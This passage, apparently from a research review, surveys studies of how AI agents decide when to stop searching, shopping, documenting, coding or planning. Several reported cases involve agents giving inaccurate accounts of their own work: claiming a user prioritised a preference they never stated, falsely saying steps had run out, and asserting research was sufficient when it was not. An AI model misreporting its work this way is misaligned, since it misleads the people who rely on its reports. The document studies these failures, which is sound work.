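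The appendix also compares runs in which the agent had already seen good evidence with runs in which it had not. If agents waited for good evidence, they would answer sooner in the first group. The untrained model answered at nearly the same point in both groups, and the trained agents' timing differed only slightly. The trained agents were still somewhat more likely to answer at turns with better evidence, so the evidence had some influence on when they stopped.

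The trained agents answered correctly 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they didn't. Here too, question difficulty could account for part of the gap.

### How reliable the evidence scores are

GPT-4.1-mini scored each set of results against the search query that produced it, not against the user's original question. If the question asks where a film's director was born, a search that identifies the director can score 2 even though the agent still needs the birthplace. An agent that sensibly keeps searching then looks too cautious, while one that answers at that point looks well calibrated. SeekBench may therefore understate how often agents answer prematurely when a question requires several facts.

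People can also misjudge whether evidence is sufficient. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that was asked who won the first Celebrity Big Brother on Channel 5, a British television channel. The agent found a passage naming Jack Dee as the winner of the first series in 2001, searched again to check which series the question meant, and then answered Jack Dee. The researchers call the answer correct and the extra searches unnecessary. But the programme moved to Channel 5 only in 2011, so the passage was not enough to answer the question and the agent's doubt was reasonable.

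The team also examined the steps in which agents assess what they know and what they still lack. Even when Search-R1 had good evidence, the retrieved text supported only about 12% of these steps. The labelling rules partly explain the low figure, because they count a step with no factual claim, such as "I still need the date", as unsupported. Still, the result suggests that an agent's written assessment of its progress is a poor guide to the evidence it has.

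### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Shopping offers a simpler test of early stopping, because the researchers know which product is best. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents requests that each had exactly one best product. Each task came in two versions with identical products and prices, but only one version used eight common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement, rankings that favour certain products, and charges that appear only late in the purchase. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the tactics and 17.3% of runs with them.

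To test the effect of prominence, the team moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and left everything else unchanged. Agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it, while purchases rose from 0 runs to 48. Since agents had usually found the product before the move and never bought it, the new position did more than make it easier to find. Because the slot was sponsored, the test does not separate the effect of appearing early from any effect of sponsorship.

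This behaviour resembles satisficing with the wrong standard. The agents were asked to find the best product on certain attributes, such as the lightest laptop, but they often accepted one that merely met the minimum requirements. Stopping after a few acceptable options does more harm when someone with other interests chooses the order of the results than when the first results are a random sample of the catalogue. The same risk applies to web research, where search engines and advertisers influence what an agent sees first.

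The most extreme result comes from a catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model run at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of control runs but in none of the 50 runs with the sales tactics. In all 50, it bought an acceptable but inferior product from the first page of results. The control version ranked the products differently, so the 90% does not show that the agent would have searched further when it had to.

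On a smaller catalogue of about 70 products per task, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the same model's success under the tactics from 51.7% to 90.0%. Longer reasoning helped much more when the agent could see much of the catalogue. In the larger catalogue, it did not make the agent go past the first of 88 pages. Agents often wrote that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so that statement is weak evidence of thorough research.

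Sometimes the agent took its standard from an irrelevant cue. In further runs on the large catalogue, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences and varied only their order. The agent never went past the third page. Of the products it inspected, it bought the one that best met the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It explained these choices by claiming that the user had prioritised that preference, although the user had not.

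In 23 failed runs, the agent found the best product but ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price. The researchers then used late charges as the only sales tactic, so that the full price of some products appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the same family, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs. In all 35, it bought a product with a late charge, treating the visible price as the full cost.

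### Stopping before the decisive fact

Agents also stopped on incomplete evidence in a study by Liu, Silva and colleagues, where no one was steering them. Their benchmark, DoGBench, tests whether agents can maintain the user documentation of open-source software. Each agent receives a copy of a project and either a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation. It must decide whether the documentation needs an update and, if so, write one. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100.

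The researchers examined the traces behind 1,267 updates and assigned one or more causes to each problem they found. These were the six most common:

| Cause of the problem | Share of updates |
|---|---|
| Explained a feature without examining how readers use it | 36.0% |
| Did not inspect the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption | 33.1% |
| Stopped searching after finding the first plausible page to edit | 30.1% |
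| Found relevant evidence but did not turn it into a list of points to cover | 27.5% |
| Settled too early on a narrow reading of the task | 27.3% |
| Drew too broad a conclusion from partial evidence | 26.3% |

The second cause is the same mistake as the office error. The agent finds related material, stops before reaching the code or specification that governs the behaviour, and fills in the rest of the explanation with what such software usually does. This is often correct, so the explanation reads well and neither the agent nor a casual reader notices the gap. Invented features were much rarer, appearing in 6.1% of updates.

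Agents also misread a lack of search results. Some searched the existing documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had deliberately left it out. Sometimes the missing page was the gap they were supposed to fill. A deliberate omission and an oversight both produce an empty search, so the agents needed other evidence to tell them apart.

Agents could also stick to an early decision despite later evidence against it. Once an agent had decided that an update was necessary, it tended to look for a place to put the text rather than reconsider whether users needed it, even if it kept reading for a long time. GPT-5.5 wrote updates for 25 of 35 changes that required none.

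This helps explain why the researchers found no clear relationship between the causes in the table and the number of turns or tokens. An agent can stop investigating early and then spend many steps drafting and polishing. Agents did not work longer on harder tasks either. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by how well the other six agents had done on it. The correlation between difficulty and effort was about 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whether effort was measured in tokens, recorded events or tool calls.

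The agents had no internet connection, but that explains little of the failure. A review of 683 runs on the hardest tasks found only 10 in which the agent tried to fetch evidence that a correct update required and the supplied files lacked.

The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. The researchers assigned causes after seeing the defects. By their main labels, only 1.3% of the updates had no material defect, too few to show whether the agents behind them searched more thoroughly. Two of the researchers work for Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents.

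### Context anxiety

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a long run gradually fills it. Agents sometimes start wrapping up their work as they approach what they believe is this limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". They may be wrong about the limit, and how much room is left doesn't determine whether they have enough evidence.

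The tendency was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Harnesses often free up space through compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and continues the same run. Compaction alone did not stop the model from finishing early, so Anthropic had to use context resets, which start a fresh agent with an empty context window and a written handover of the work so far. Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent doesn't get anything the handover leaves out.

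The next model the company tried in the harness, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped behaving this way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account reports how often either model behaved this way, so the size of the change is unknown. Both accounts come from engineers who build these systems, and an improvement in one model does not show that the problem is gone from others.

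The name is shorthand for a pattern in the model's output, as is the phrase "wants to finish". The agent in the cricket example showed a similar pattern when it incorrectly claimed to be running out of steps.

### Stopping with most of the budget left

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on much longer work. They asked an agent to write a conference paper on the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source harness OpenClaw, had $3,000 of model use per question, additional computing power and, after an extension, six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's two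 papers and rejected both.

The personas run spent just over a third of the $3,000 and the other run about 40%, and both ended with hours left. The agents could check their money, computing power and time at any moment, and the logs contain many such checks. The researchers had encouraged them to use what remained. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing agent had again recommended rejection.

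The agents had stopped exploring much earlier. In trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so for the main runs the researchers required 48 hours of exploration before any writing. A reviewing subagent could waive this requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration, got some positive results from the first of its three methods, and settled on that method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments, then argued that no solution of the kind existed and did not change course in the more than 100 hours that remained.

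This early commitment appears to have done more damage than leaving money unspent. Kirgis and colleagues expect that extra time would only have produced longer papers with the same central flaws, because the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If that is right, the agents' main mistake was to stop looking for a better approach too soon, rather than to hand over their papers too soon, because they were then refining work that could not succeed.

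One study suggests that agents misjudge how much they can do in a given time. In seven hours, a person might revise a paper once more, while an agent can edit it hundreds of times. Models learn largely from text written by people, so their estimates may reflect human working speeds. This is a plausible guess, but the study did not test it.

A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in a different way. This time the harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, and began testing a promising solution on a larger scale only when little money was left. The resulting paper had many of the same weaknesses, including experiments too small to support its conclusions.

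Two papers and one repeat cannot establish how often agents behave like this. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result. A software fault reset the sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and each reset lost some of the agent's context. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), that they are known for a particular position on how fast AI might automate its own development, which could have influenced the research. The record of unspent budgets, however, does not depend on the reviewers' opinions.

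Agents can also cut short the work that would produce their evidence. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 research tasks on language models, some with training runs lasting many hours. In one case, a training run needed about 10 hours and the agent had about 21 hours left. The agent wrote that progress was slow and its time limited, stopped the training, and looked for a faster method. This made its final result worse. The researchers call this impatience, but they give only this example and do not report how often it happened. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are also more than a year old.

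In that case the agent had enough time for the training run but acted as if it did not, much as a model with context anxiety acts as if it has run out of context. The agent did not hand over its work early, though.

### Working on after the task is solved

Coding agents often make the opposite error and keep working after they have solved the task. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. The agents never saw these tests or their results. The termination lag is S − F, where F is the step at which the code first passes and S is the step at which the agent stops. Dividing the lag by S gives the share of the run that came after the solution.

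The main experiments used two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in Python projects, and on a version covering nine programming languages. The team also tested two commercial models on the Python tasks. These are the medians for successful runs on the Python tasks:

| Model | Steps after the first correct version | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
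| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |

In runs that reached a correct version, the agent's first edit was often correct. On the Python tasks, this happened in 82% of such runs for Qwen3-Coder and 80% for GPT-6 Luna. The lowest figure was 38%, for a third open model on a harder set.

An agent with perfect hindsight could have avoided the whole lag, but a realistic agent could avoid only part of it, because it cannot see the official tests and so doesn't know when its code has passed them. A careful programmer in that position would also keep checking. Across the models for which Cim and colleagues give a breakdown, agents spent 48–63% of the extra steps on verification, such as running the project's own tests or writing new ones, and another 15–29% on reading files and reviewing changes.

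In 1–8% of runs that reached a correct version, the agent broke it with extra work and handed over faulty code. Laguna-XS.2 was particularly unstable on the tasks in nine languages. Of its runs that reached a correct version, it broke the code and then repaired it in 31%, and broke it without repairing it in another 8%. These figures count a version as correct if it passes the official tests. Liu, Silva and colleagues note that OpenAI has questioned SWE-bench Verified because narrow tests can reject correct solutions. Some versions counted as faulty may therefore have been correct.

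The same agents also submitted a lot of wrong code. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Python tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Its median run took 53 steps across all tasks and 48 across the solved ones, so it did not work much longer on the tasks it failed. In a second harness, the gap was wider, at 52 steps against 37. Some of the failed runs may have been premature output, but the measurements do not show whether more steps would have produced correct code.

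### Whether one explanation covers both errors

Coding agents keep working for a third or more of a run after solving the task, while the research agents left more than half of their money unspent. Neither a general tendency to finish early nor one to keep working explains both errors. Both make sense if stopping depends only loosely on the evidence, so that other cues can lead an agent to stop too early or too late.

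Several findings support this explanation. The strongest is from the shopping experiment, because the researchers controlled the change. They moved one product while keeping the facts about every product the same, and this changed what agents accepted. The documentation agents put no more effort into hard tasks than into easy ones, as one would expect if they weren't responding to how much they still had to find out. Search-R1 made both errors in the same experiment, answering without good evidence in 22.6% of runs and failing to answer despite good evidence in 18.7%.

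A general weakness in judging evidence is too simple an explanation. The trained agents in SeekBench answered more readily as their evidence improved, and higher reasoning effort made GPT-5.6 Sol far better at shopping from a small catalogue, so the connection between evidence and stopping varies with the model and its settings. The studies also compare different agents on different kinds of work. Coding agents may have learned to run tests before finishing because tests are informative and take little effort, while shopping agents may have learned to buy once a product meets the requirements. Separate habits like these would produce much the same pattern as a general weakness.

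To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to give one agent the same task several times, change only the quality of the evidence, and see whether the agent stops at a different point. The experiment with the sabotaged search tool, described in the first section, comes close. Most agents in it judged the evidence correctly but kept searching. The research agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did the reverse, handing over their papers even though their own reviewers kept rejecting them. In both cases the agent already had a sound verdict and did not act on it, so a more accurate judgment of the evidence would not have been enough.

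## When the deliverable is a plan

The documentation agents in the previous section filled gaps in their evidence with plausible assumptions. A plan leaves even more room for such assumptions, because every step depends on conditions the agent may never have checked. The office plan is based on the assumptions that the old provider allows the export in one weekend, the new storage is large enough and staff can log in on Monday.

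A model can write such a plan fluently from memory because plans of the same kind are so similar. Nearly every file migration has an inventory, a trial run, a transfer and a final check. The specific details, such as the export cap, have to come from research, but a plan without them still looks complete.

A code change can fail a test at once, but no test checks the office plan when the agent hands it over. The plan can fail only once someone starts the transfer, and by then the firm may have cancelled its old contract.

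### From a gap in the research to a gap in the plan

An agent that researches too little can leave a whole topic out of its plan. If it never looks into shared links, the plan has no step for them, and clients' links stop working after the move. A reader can easily miss the omission because the plan contains no false sentence.

The agent may also rely on outdated knowledge, such as a price the provider has since changed. Anthropic had a related problem when it wanted a coding agent to build AI features into applications. It took many rounds of prompting to get this right, because the techniques were so recent that the model's training data contained little about them.

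Finally, a plan can contain a step that nobody can carry out, like the one-weekend transfer. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark where software can detect many such steps. It includes 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English. The agent queries a database of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a priced itinerary with a minute-by-minute schedule. Some tasks contain obstacles that the agent can discover only by querying the database, such as an attraction closed on the planned day. The best model, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, got the whole itinerary right in 35.0% of runs.

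The team examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, including 80 travel runs. Some agents never looked up travel times between places, and they skipped these searches more often when the user wanted to see more attractions. But missing research was not the most common problem. In the travel runs, the team counted 101 failures to combine decisions into a workable whole, such as overlapping activities, and another 86 conflicts with common sense or with facts available to the agent, such as booking four seats on a flight with two left.

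Models that made more tool calls generally wrote better itineraries, and GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per task, but comparing different models does not isolate the effect of searching. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 63.1 to 75.1, while its tool calls fell from 79.5 to 72.9 per task. Better use of the facts can therefore improve a plan even with slightly less searching.

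### The arithmetic of unchecked assumptions

Suppose a plan depends on eight independent assumptions, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, and fails if any of them is wrong. The probability that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so the plan will probably fail even though each assumption is probably right.

Now suppose that checking an assumption, and changing the plan if the assumption is wrong, raises the probability for that part of the plan to 0.99.

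| Assumptions checked | Calculation | Probability that the plan holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9⁸ | 0.43 |
| Four | 0.99⁴ × 0.9⁴ | 0.63 |
| All eight | 0.99⁸ | 0.92 |

Each check multiplies the plan's chance of working, initially 43%, by 1.1, so later checks add more than earlier ones. The first adds about 4 percentage points and the eighth about 8. If a working plan is worth 100 points and each check deducts 5, the first check gains only 4.3 points and is not worth making by itself. All eight together gain 49 points for a deduction of 40. An agent that considers only the next check would make none and deliver the plan unchecked.

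This result depends on one wrong assumption making the whole plan fail. If each wrong assumption reduced the plan's value by only an eighth, every check would gain about 1 point, less than the 5 points deducted for it.

Dependence between the assumptions changes the calculation. If all eight come from the same help page, and they are either all right or all wrong, the plan holds with a probability of 0.9 and checking one assumption is enough. Making one assumption more likely to hold can also make another less likely to hold. Closing the office for the transfer, for example, makes it more likely that nobody will edit the files, but less likely that someone will be there to approve a login. In the worst case, no two assumptions ever fail together, and the plan holds with a probability of only 0.2. The average number of wrong assumptions per plan is 0.8 in all these cases, but dependence changes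 whether the errors are concentrated in a few plans or spread over many.

The travel results suggest that errors tend to cluster in the same itineraries. Zhang and colleagues scored each itinerary on eight aspects of feasibility, such as timing and cost, and on whether it met all the user's personal requirements. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the feasibility aspects on average and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of runs. If these results were independent, at most 31% of its itineraries would have been fully correct, but 35.0% were. For Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, the corresponding figures are 11% and 22.7%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how many of these plans were fully correct, although most still failed.

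### Which assumptions to check first

When every assumption is essential and all checks take equal effort, the agent should check the least certain assumption first. Raising an assumption's probability from 0.7 to 0.99 improves the plan's chance of success by 41%, while raising one from 0.95 to 0.99 improves it by only 4%.

Most real assumptions differ in how much damage they do if they are wrong, so the agent also needs to consider that damage. In the office plan, suppose there is a 10% chance that an export cap would delay the move by 20 working days, and a 30% chance that a double-booked training room would delay it by half a day. The expected delays are 2 days and 0.15 days. The agent should check the export cap first, even though it is more confident that the cap won't delay the move.

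An agent's probability estimates are often unreliable, so it also helps to consider how an error would affect the rest of the plan. The agent needs to check an assumption before delivery if many later steps depend on it or if it leads to something irreversible, such as cancelling a contract. It can leave an assumption unchecked if an error would show up harmlessly on the first morning of work. If a single bad result would end the project, the agent should start with the check that has the highest chance of a bad result for the effort it takes, because this may make the remaining checks unnecessary.

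### Fixed and revised outlines

These rules require a list of assumptions, and an agent has to write that list before it knows much about the subject. Research agents face the same problem with the outline of a report, which is a plan for their own work. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *WebWeaver*, compare three ways of ordering the work:

- The agent gathers all its information and then writes. Without an outline to guide it, the report tends to be incoherent.
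- The agent fixes an outline first and searches for material to fill it. The outline comes from the model's internal and often outdated knowledge, so a development the model has never heard of gets no heading and no search.
- The agent alternates between searching and revising the outline, so that new evidence can add a section and an empty section can prompt another search.

They also describe a variant in which the agent searches broadly and then commits to a fixed outline. This bases the outline on evidence but limits the report to what the first, undirected searches happened to find.

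In WebWeaver, a planning agent chooses at each step whether to search, revise the outline or stop. It attaches evidence to each section and is instructed to search again for any section that has none. A writing agent then writes the report section by section, retrieving only the evidence attached to the current one. The outline provides a partial standard for when to stop, because it shows which sections lack evidence but not which topics it has left out.

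The team tested the system on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks for which a judge model compares each report with a reference report. A score of 50 means the two are equally good. With the open model Qwen3-235B, WebWeaver scored 50.80, while a plain ReAct agent with the same model and search tools scored 46.16. WebWeaver also writes differently, so this difference does not measure the effect of outlining alone. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4, the team kept the research the same and changed only the writing. Reports scored 46.02 when the writer received all the evidence at once and 50.48 when it worked from selected evidence, a gap almost as large as the one between the two systems.

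To test revision more directly, the team took only tasks in which the planner had written three versions of the outline, then used the same writing method to produce a report from each version.

| Outline used | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearchGym |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 48.15 | 95.68 |
| Second version | 49.26 | 96.00 |
| Third version | 49.55 | 96.32 |

The gains are small, and on DeepResearch Bench most of the improvement came with the first revision. Later outlines also drew on more searching, so the scores reflect both better organisation and more evidence. The planner wrote exactly three versions in only 21% of runs on this benchmark, and those may be the tasks where revision helps most.

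The first version already followed some searching, so this test compares an early outline based on evidence with a later one and does not cover outlines written before any research. The criticism that such outlines rest on outdated knowledge is sound, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much damage this does.

The planner was instructed to update the outline at least three times, but in 74% of runs on DeepResearch Bench it completed only one or two rounds. The small gain from the third version suggests that stopping early did little harm to the reports. A full run with Claude Sonnet 4 took about 29 minutes and cost $2.82 in model usage per report.

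### Planning early and lightly

An agent can also make fewer assumptions in a plan by leaving details open. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications in which a planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The engineer who built the system told the planner to be ambitious about scope but to avoid detailed technical instructions, because of a concern that if the planner got a technical detail wrong, the error would affect everything the building agent did afterwards.

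For a retro video game maker, the planner produced a specification with 16 features, divided into ten stages of work. The technical details came later, before each stage, when the building agent and an evaluating agent agreed on what to build and how to test it. Their agreement for the third stage alone had 27 criteria. By then, the builder could base its decisions on existing code.

Planning still mattered. When the engineer gave the builder only the original request, it started building without writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features. The builder had decided the scope of its task too early, much as some documentation agents settled on a narrow reading of their task.

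This is one engineer's account, and it does not count features across repeated runs. Part of the planner's benefit may come from the instruction to be ambitious, which the builder did not receive when working alone. The engineer also did not report trying a planner that specified technical details, so the cascade of errors was a reason for the design but not a measured result.

The approach nevertheless suggests that a plan needs enough research to support what it commits to. If a planner leaves four of the eight assumptions in the earlier example open, the plan depends only on the other four, which all hold with a probability of 0.66 even if no one checks them. Someone still has to settle the open questions later, and this works well only if that person or agent can find the answers with little effort and still change course.

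A coding agent can often do so, because it can run the program and see an error within minutes. But the office manager may need a new contract with the old provider if a problem is discovered on the transfer weekend. The agent should therefore confirm the export speed before handing over the plan, but it can leave the folder names until later.

A plan with little detail can also hide premature output. "Transfer the files" is accurate, but it leaves the manager to discover the export cap. The plan is more useful if it includes the open question, who should settle it, and by when.

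### Asking the user

Some of the facts a plan depends on are not on the web, such as whether the office can close on a Friday or which files the manager considers confidential. The agent can only get these by asking the user, so asking is a form of research.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search agents recognise such situations. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points in total. Each task is a chain of questions in which later answers depend on earlier ones. The researchers made some of the questions ambiguous, for example by replacing a specific detail with one that fits several candidates. If the agent asked a relevant question, a language model playing the user supplied a clue.

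One task refers to a company's award-winning game, but two of the company's games fit the description. If the agent picks the wrong one, it can still find a publisher and continue, but every later step will concern the wrong game, and nothing in the search results will show the mistake. A wrong assumption early in a plan can make later steps wrong in the same way.

The researchers analysed the behaviour of nine models at the 146 ambiguous points that all of them reached. These are averages across the models:

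| What the agent did | Share of cases | Got past the point |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed after at most three searches | 31% | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 35% | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 32% | 93.4% |
| Asked before searching | 1% | Not reported |

Agents guessed in about two thirds of cases. Those that searched longer before guessing did slightly worse than those that guessed quickly, perhaps because harder points led to longer searches. Searching also helped little because the web can show that two games won awards, but not which one the user has in mind. With two candidates, a random guess would be right half the time.

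The success rate for asking overstates what an agent could expect in practice, because the simulated user always had a clue that would resolve the ambiguity. A real manager may not know the answer, may misunderstand the question or may take a day to reply. Agents may also have asked more often where the ambiguity was easier to recognise. Still, for every model, the success rate was at least 29 percentage points higher for asking than for guessing.

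Most agents asked good questions when they asked at all. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them addressed the right ambiguity. A reminder that the request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy on whole tasks from 28.6% to 33.7% across ten models. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the reminder, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Removing the ambiguity altogether helped far more, raising accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points in the five models tested this way.

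### Studies of planning modes

Many coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, have a planning mode in which the user reviews the agent's plan before work begins. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design in which a planning agent explores the code with read-only tools, then writes a plan for the user to approve or send back. If a later test failure reveals a deeper problem, the main agent can request a revised plan. Without editing tools, the planner cannot change code too soon, but it can still write a plan before it has read enough.

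*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study of a planning mode for spreadsheets. Twenty-four people used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without the mode. In planning mode, the agent studied the workbook, asked about ambiguities and wrote a plan of at most seven short steps. If the user skipped a question whose answer the agent needed, the agent wrote its assumption into the plan, where the user could see and correct it.

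With the planning mode, participants spent more effort answering questions beforehand and less refining the result, and they rated the experience more highly. The finished workbooks were not notably different with or without the mode. People without it could correct the agent's mistakes afterwards, so the similar workbooks don't show that planning was useless. They suggest that early questions can replace some later corrections when corrections are easy, as they usually are in a spreadsheet. The researchers did not measure how the amount the agent read before planning affected the outcome.

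Studies of coding agents leave the same question open. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) compares telling agents to plan before coding with telling them to simply solve the task. For each of three OpenAI models, planning first raised some scores and lowered others. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) switches planning on and off, but its planning prompt encourages the agent to write a plan before doing anything else, so the study varies whether there is a plan, not how much research supports it. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), one model writes a plan once and passes it to another, and the paper warns that revising the plan or adding feedback from running the code might change the results.

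Evidence from everyday software projects is just as limited. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examines plan files in public projects and calls the files' effect on the finished work the most pressing open question. The files contained no sign that agents had used planning to clarify requirements or explore alternative designs.

None of these studies isolates the effect of research done before the plan. *PAUSE* (2026), which has a coding agent plan before its first edit, comes closest to proposing a suitable test. It suggests giving the planner either a small selection of relevant observations or an equally long excerpt chosen at random, then comparing the repairs that follow. The hypothesis is that a few relevant facts will help more than a long record full of repeated and untested guesses. If so, the number of files an agent read would be a poor guide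 to whether it was ready to plan, a problem that also affects measures of research depth in general. Harnesses that block edits until the agent has gathered evidence would have to check both what the evidence supports and how much there is.

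## What instructions in the prompt can change

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. An agent reads the prompt at every step, so an instruction can influence when it stops without any change to the model or the harness. The instruction can set how much research to do, which questions to cover or how much evidence is enough, or it can explain who will rely on the result. However, an agent can appear to follow any of these instructions without doing the research they are meant to prompt.

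### The amount of research

The most direct instruction sets a minimum number of searches before writing, such as ten. An agent that follows it cannot deliver after three searches, even if its draft looks complete. But it can still reach ten by rewording one query or running searches whose results it never opens. The agent in the office example could have run ten searches without reading the help page. On an easy question, the same minimum forces unnecessary searches.

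In June 2025, Anthropic described rules that vary the amount with the task. Its agents had struggled to judge how much effort a question deserved, so the company put these guidelines into the prompts of its research system:

| Task | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure |

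Anthropic added these rules largely because early versions had put too much effort into simple queries. The lower figure in each range could also discourage the agent from stopping after a very short search. However, the agent has to classify the question before researching it, so a hard question that looks simple gets too small an allowance. Anthropic reports no comparison of results with and without the rules.

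Agents also ignore numerical minimums. WebWeaver's planner usually made fewer than the three outline revisions its prompt required, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues stopped exploring before their 48 hours were up.

Developers can also adjust many models' reasoning effort through a setting outside the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.5*, warns that higher effort can lead to unnecessary searching when the prompt has weak stopping criteria. OpenAI recommends raising the setting only when a developer's own tests show a gain.

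### The questions to cover

If an agent lists its questions before it searches, it can later check its draft against the list. A question such as "How much can we export per day?" stays in its context, so the agent can notice if the draft doesn't answer it. Without the list, nothing would alert the agent to a page it never opened.

*Prompt guidance for GPT-5.4*, a note on Histre, a site for sharing web highlights, quotes a research procedure from OpenAI. The agent lists three to six sub-questions, searches for each, follows one or two further leads, and then resolves contradictions and writes. The further leads matter because the agent writes its list when it knows least about the subject. A fixed outline has the same weakness.

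An agent can technically follow the instruction by choosing questions it can already answer, or by accepting any passage on the right topic as an answer. The user can prevent the first by supplying the questions, but would need to know what to ask, and the office manager had probably never heard of export caps.

OpenAI also suggests a checklist for implementation plans that covers the requirements and where the plan addresses each one, the systems involved, ways to validate the work, what happens on failure, and open questions that could materially affect the implementation. Most of these items describe the finished plan, so a model can fill them in from memory.

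### The standard for enough evidence

If the prompt doesn't say when research is sufficient, an agent may stop when its draft looks complete. OpenAI suggests telling the agent to check after each result whether it can answer the core request with useful evidence and citations for its factual claims, and to answer once it can.

For ordinary questions, OpenAI makes the standard more specific with what it calls a retrieval budget, which is a set of conditions for searching again instead of a limit on searches. The agent begins with one broad search. It searches again only in these cases:

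- The results do not answer the core question, or a required fact is missing.
- The user asked for a comparison or for exhaustive coverage.
- The agent needs to read a particular document or record.
- The answer would otherwise contain an important claim without support.

The last condition would apply to the office plan, because nothing supports the one-weekend timetable. But the agent would have to recognise the timetable as a claim about the provider rather than an ordinary part of drafting a plan.

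An agent can also simply declare that it has passed the test, and the SeekBench results suggest that such self-assessments don't reliably reflect the evidence. Asking the agent for the passage that supports each main claim makes an unsupported declaration harder to write and easier for a reader to catch. Anthropic similarly advises users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to have the agent show the test output instead of asserting that the tests passed.

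The GPT-5.4 procedure ends with a different standard, under which the agent stops only when more searching is unlikely to change the conclusion. This is the value-of-information rule, so it also fails when the agent is overconfident.

### The purpose of the deliverable

A prompt can also include who will use the result and the consequences of a mistake, which changes how much a right answer is worth. In the earlier example with answers A and B, a right answer earned 100 points, a search took away 5, and searching was worthwhile when the agent's confidence in A was below 0.85. If a right answer earns only 20 points, that threshold falls to 0.65. If it earns 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.895.

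The confidence threshold for skipping a search never rises above 0.90, so an agent that wrongly puts its confidence at 0.95 will skip the search no matter how high the stakes are. Describing the stakes can correct an agent that undervalues accuracy, but not one that is overconfident.

The agent can respond by changing only the form of its output, adding caveats or adopting a more serious tone. OpenAI's example of an instruction about readers, to write for senior business people in under 400 words, concerns only the length and structure of the text. To change the research, an instruction would have to connect the reader to a decision, for instance by including the fact that the firm will cancel its old contract on the date in the plan.

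### Instructions for leaving a broken source

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the study of sabotaged search described in the first section, contains the most careful test of such instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 300 questions, each with ten Wikipedia paragraphs to search, and allowed eight actions, including the answer. The search tool behaved in one of six ways: it never failed, always failed, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or failed from the third result onwards. Agents that always gave up at once and agents that never gave up would both do badly.

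To learn what the agent made of each result, the team copied the conversation and asked on the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this question in its own run. The researchers then compared several versions of the prompt:

- Permission: the agent may answer from its own knowledge if the search results don't help.
- Stated rule: the prompt adds that after five useless results in a row, the agent should stop searching and answer.
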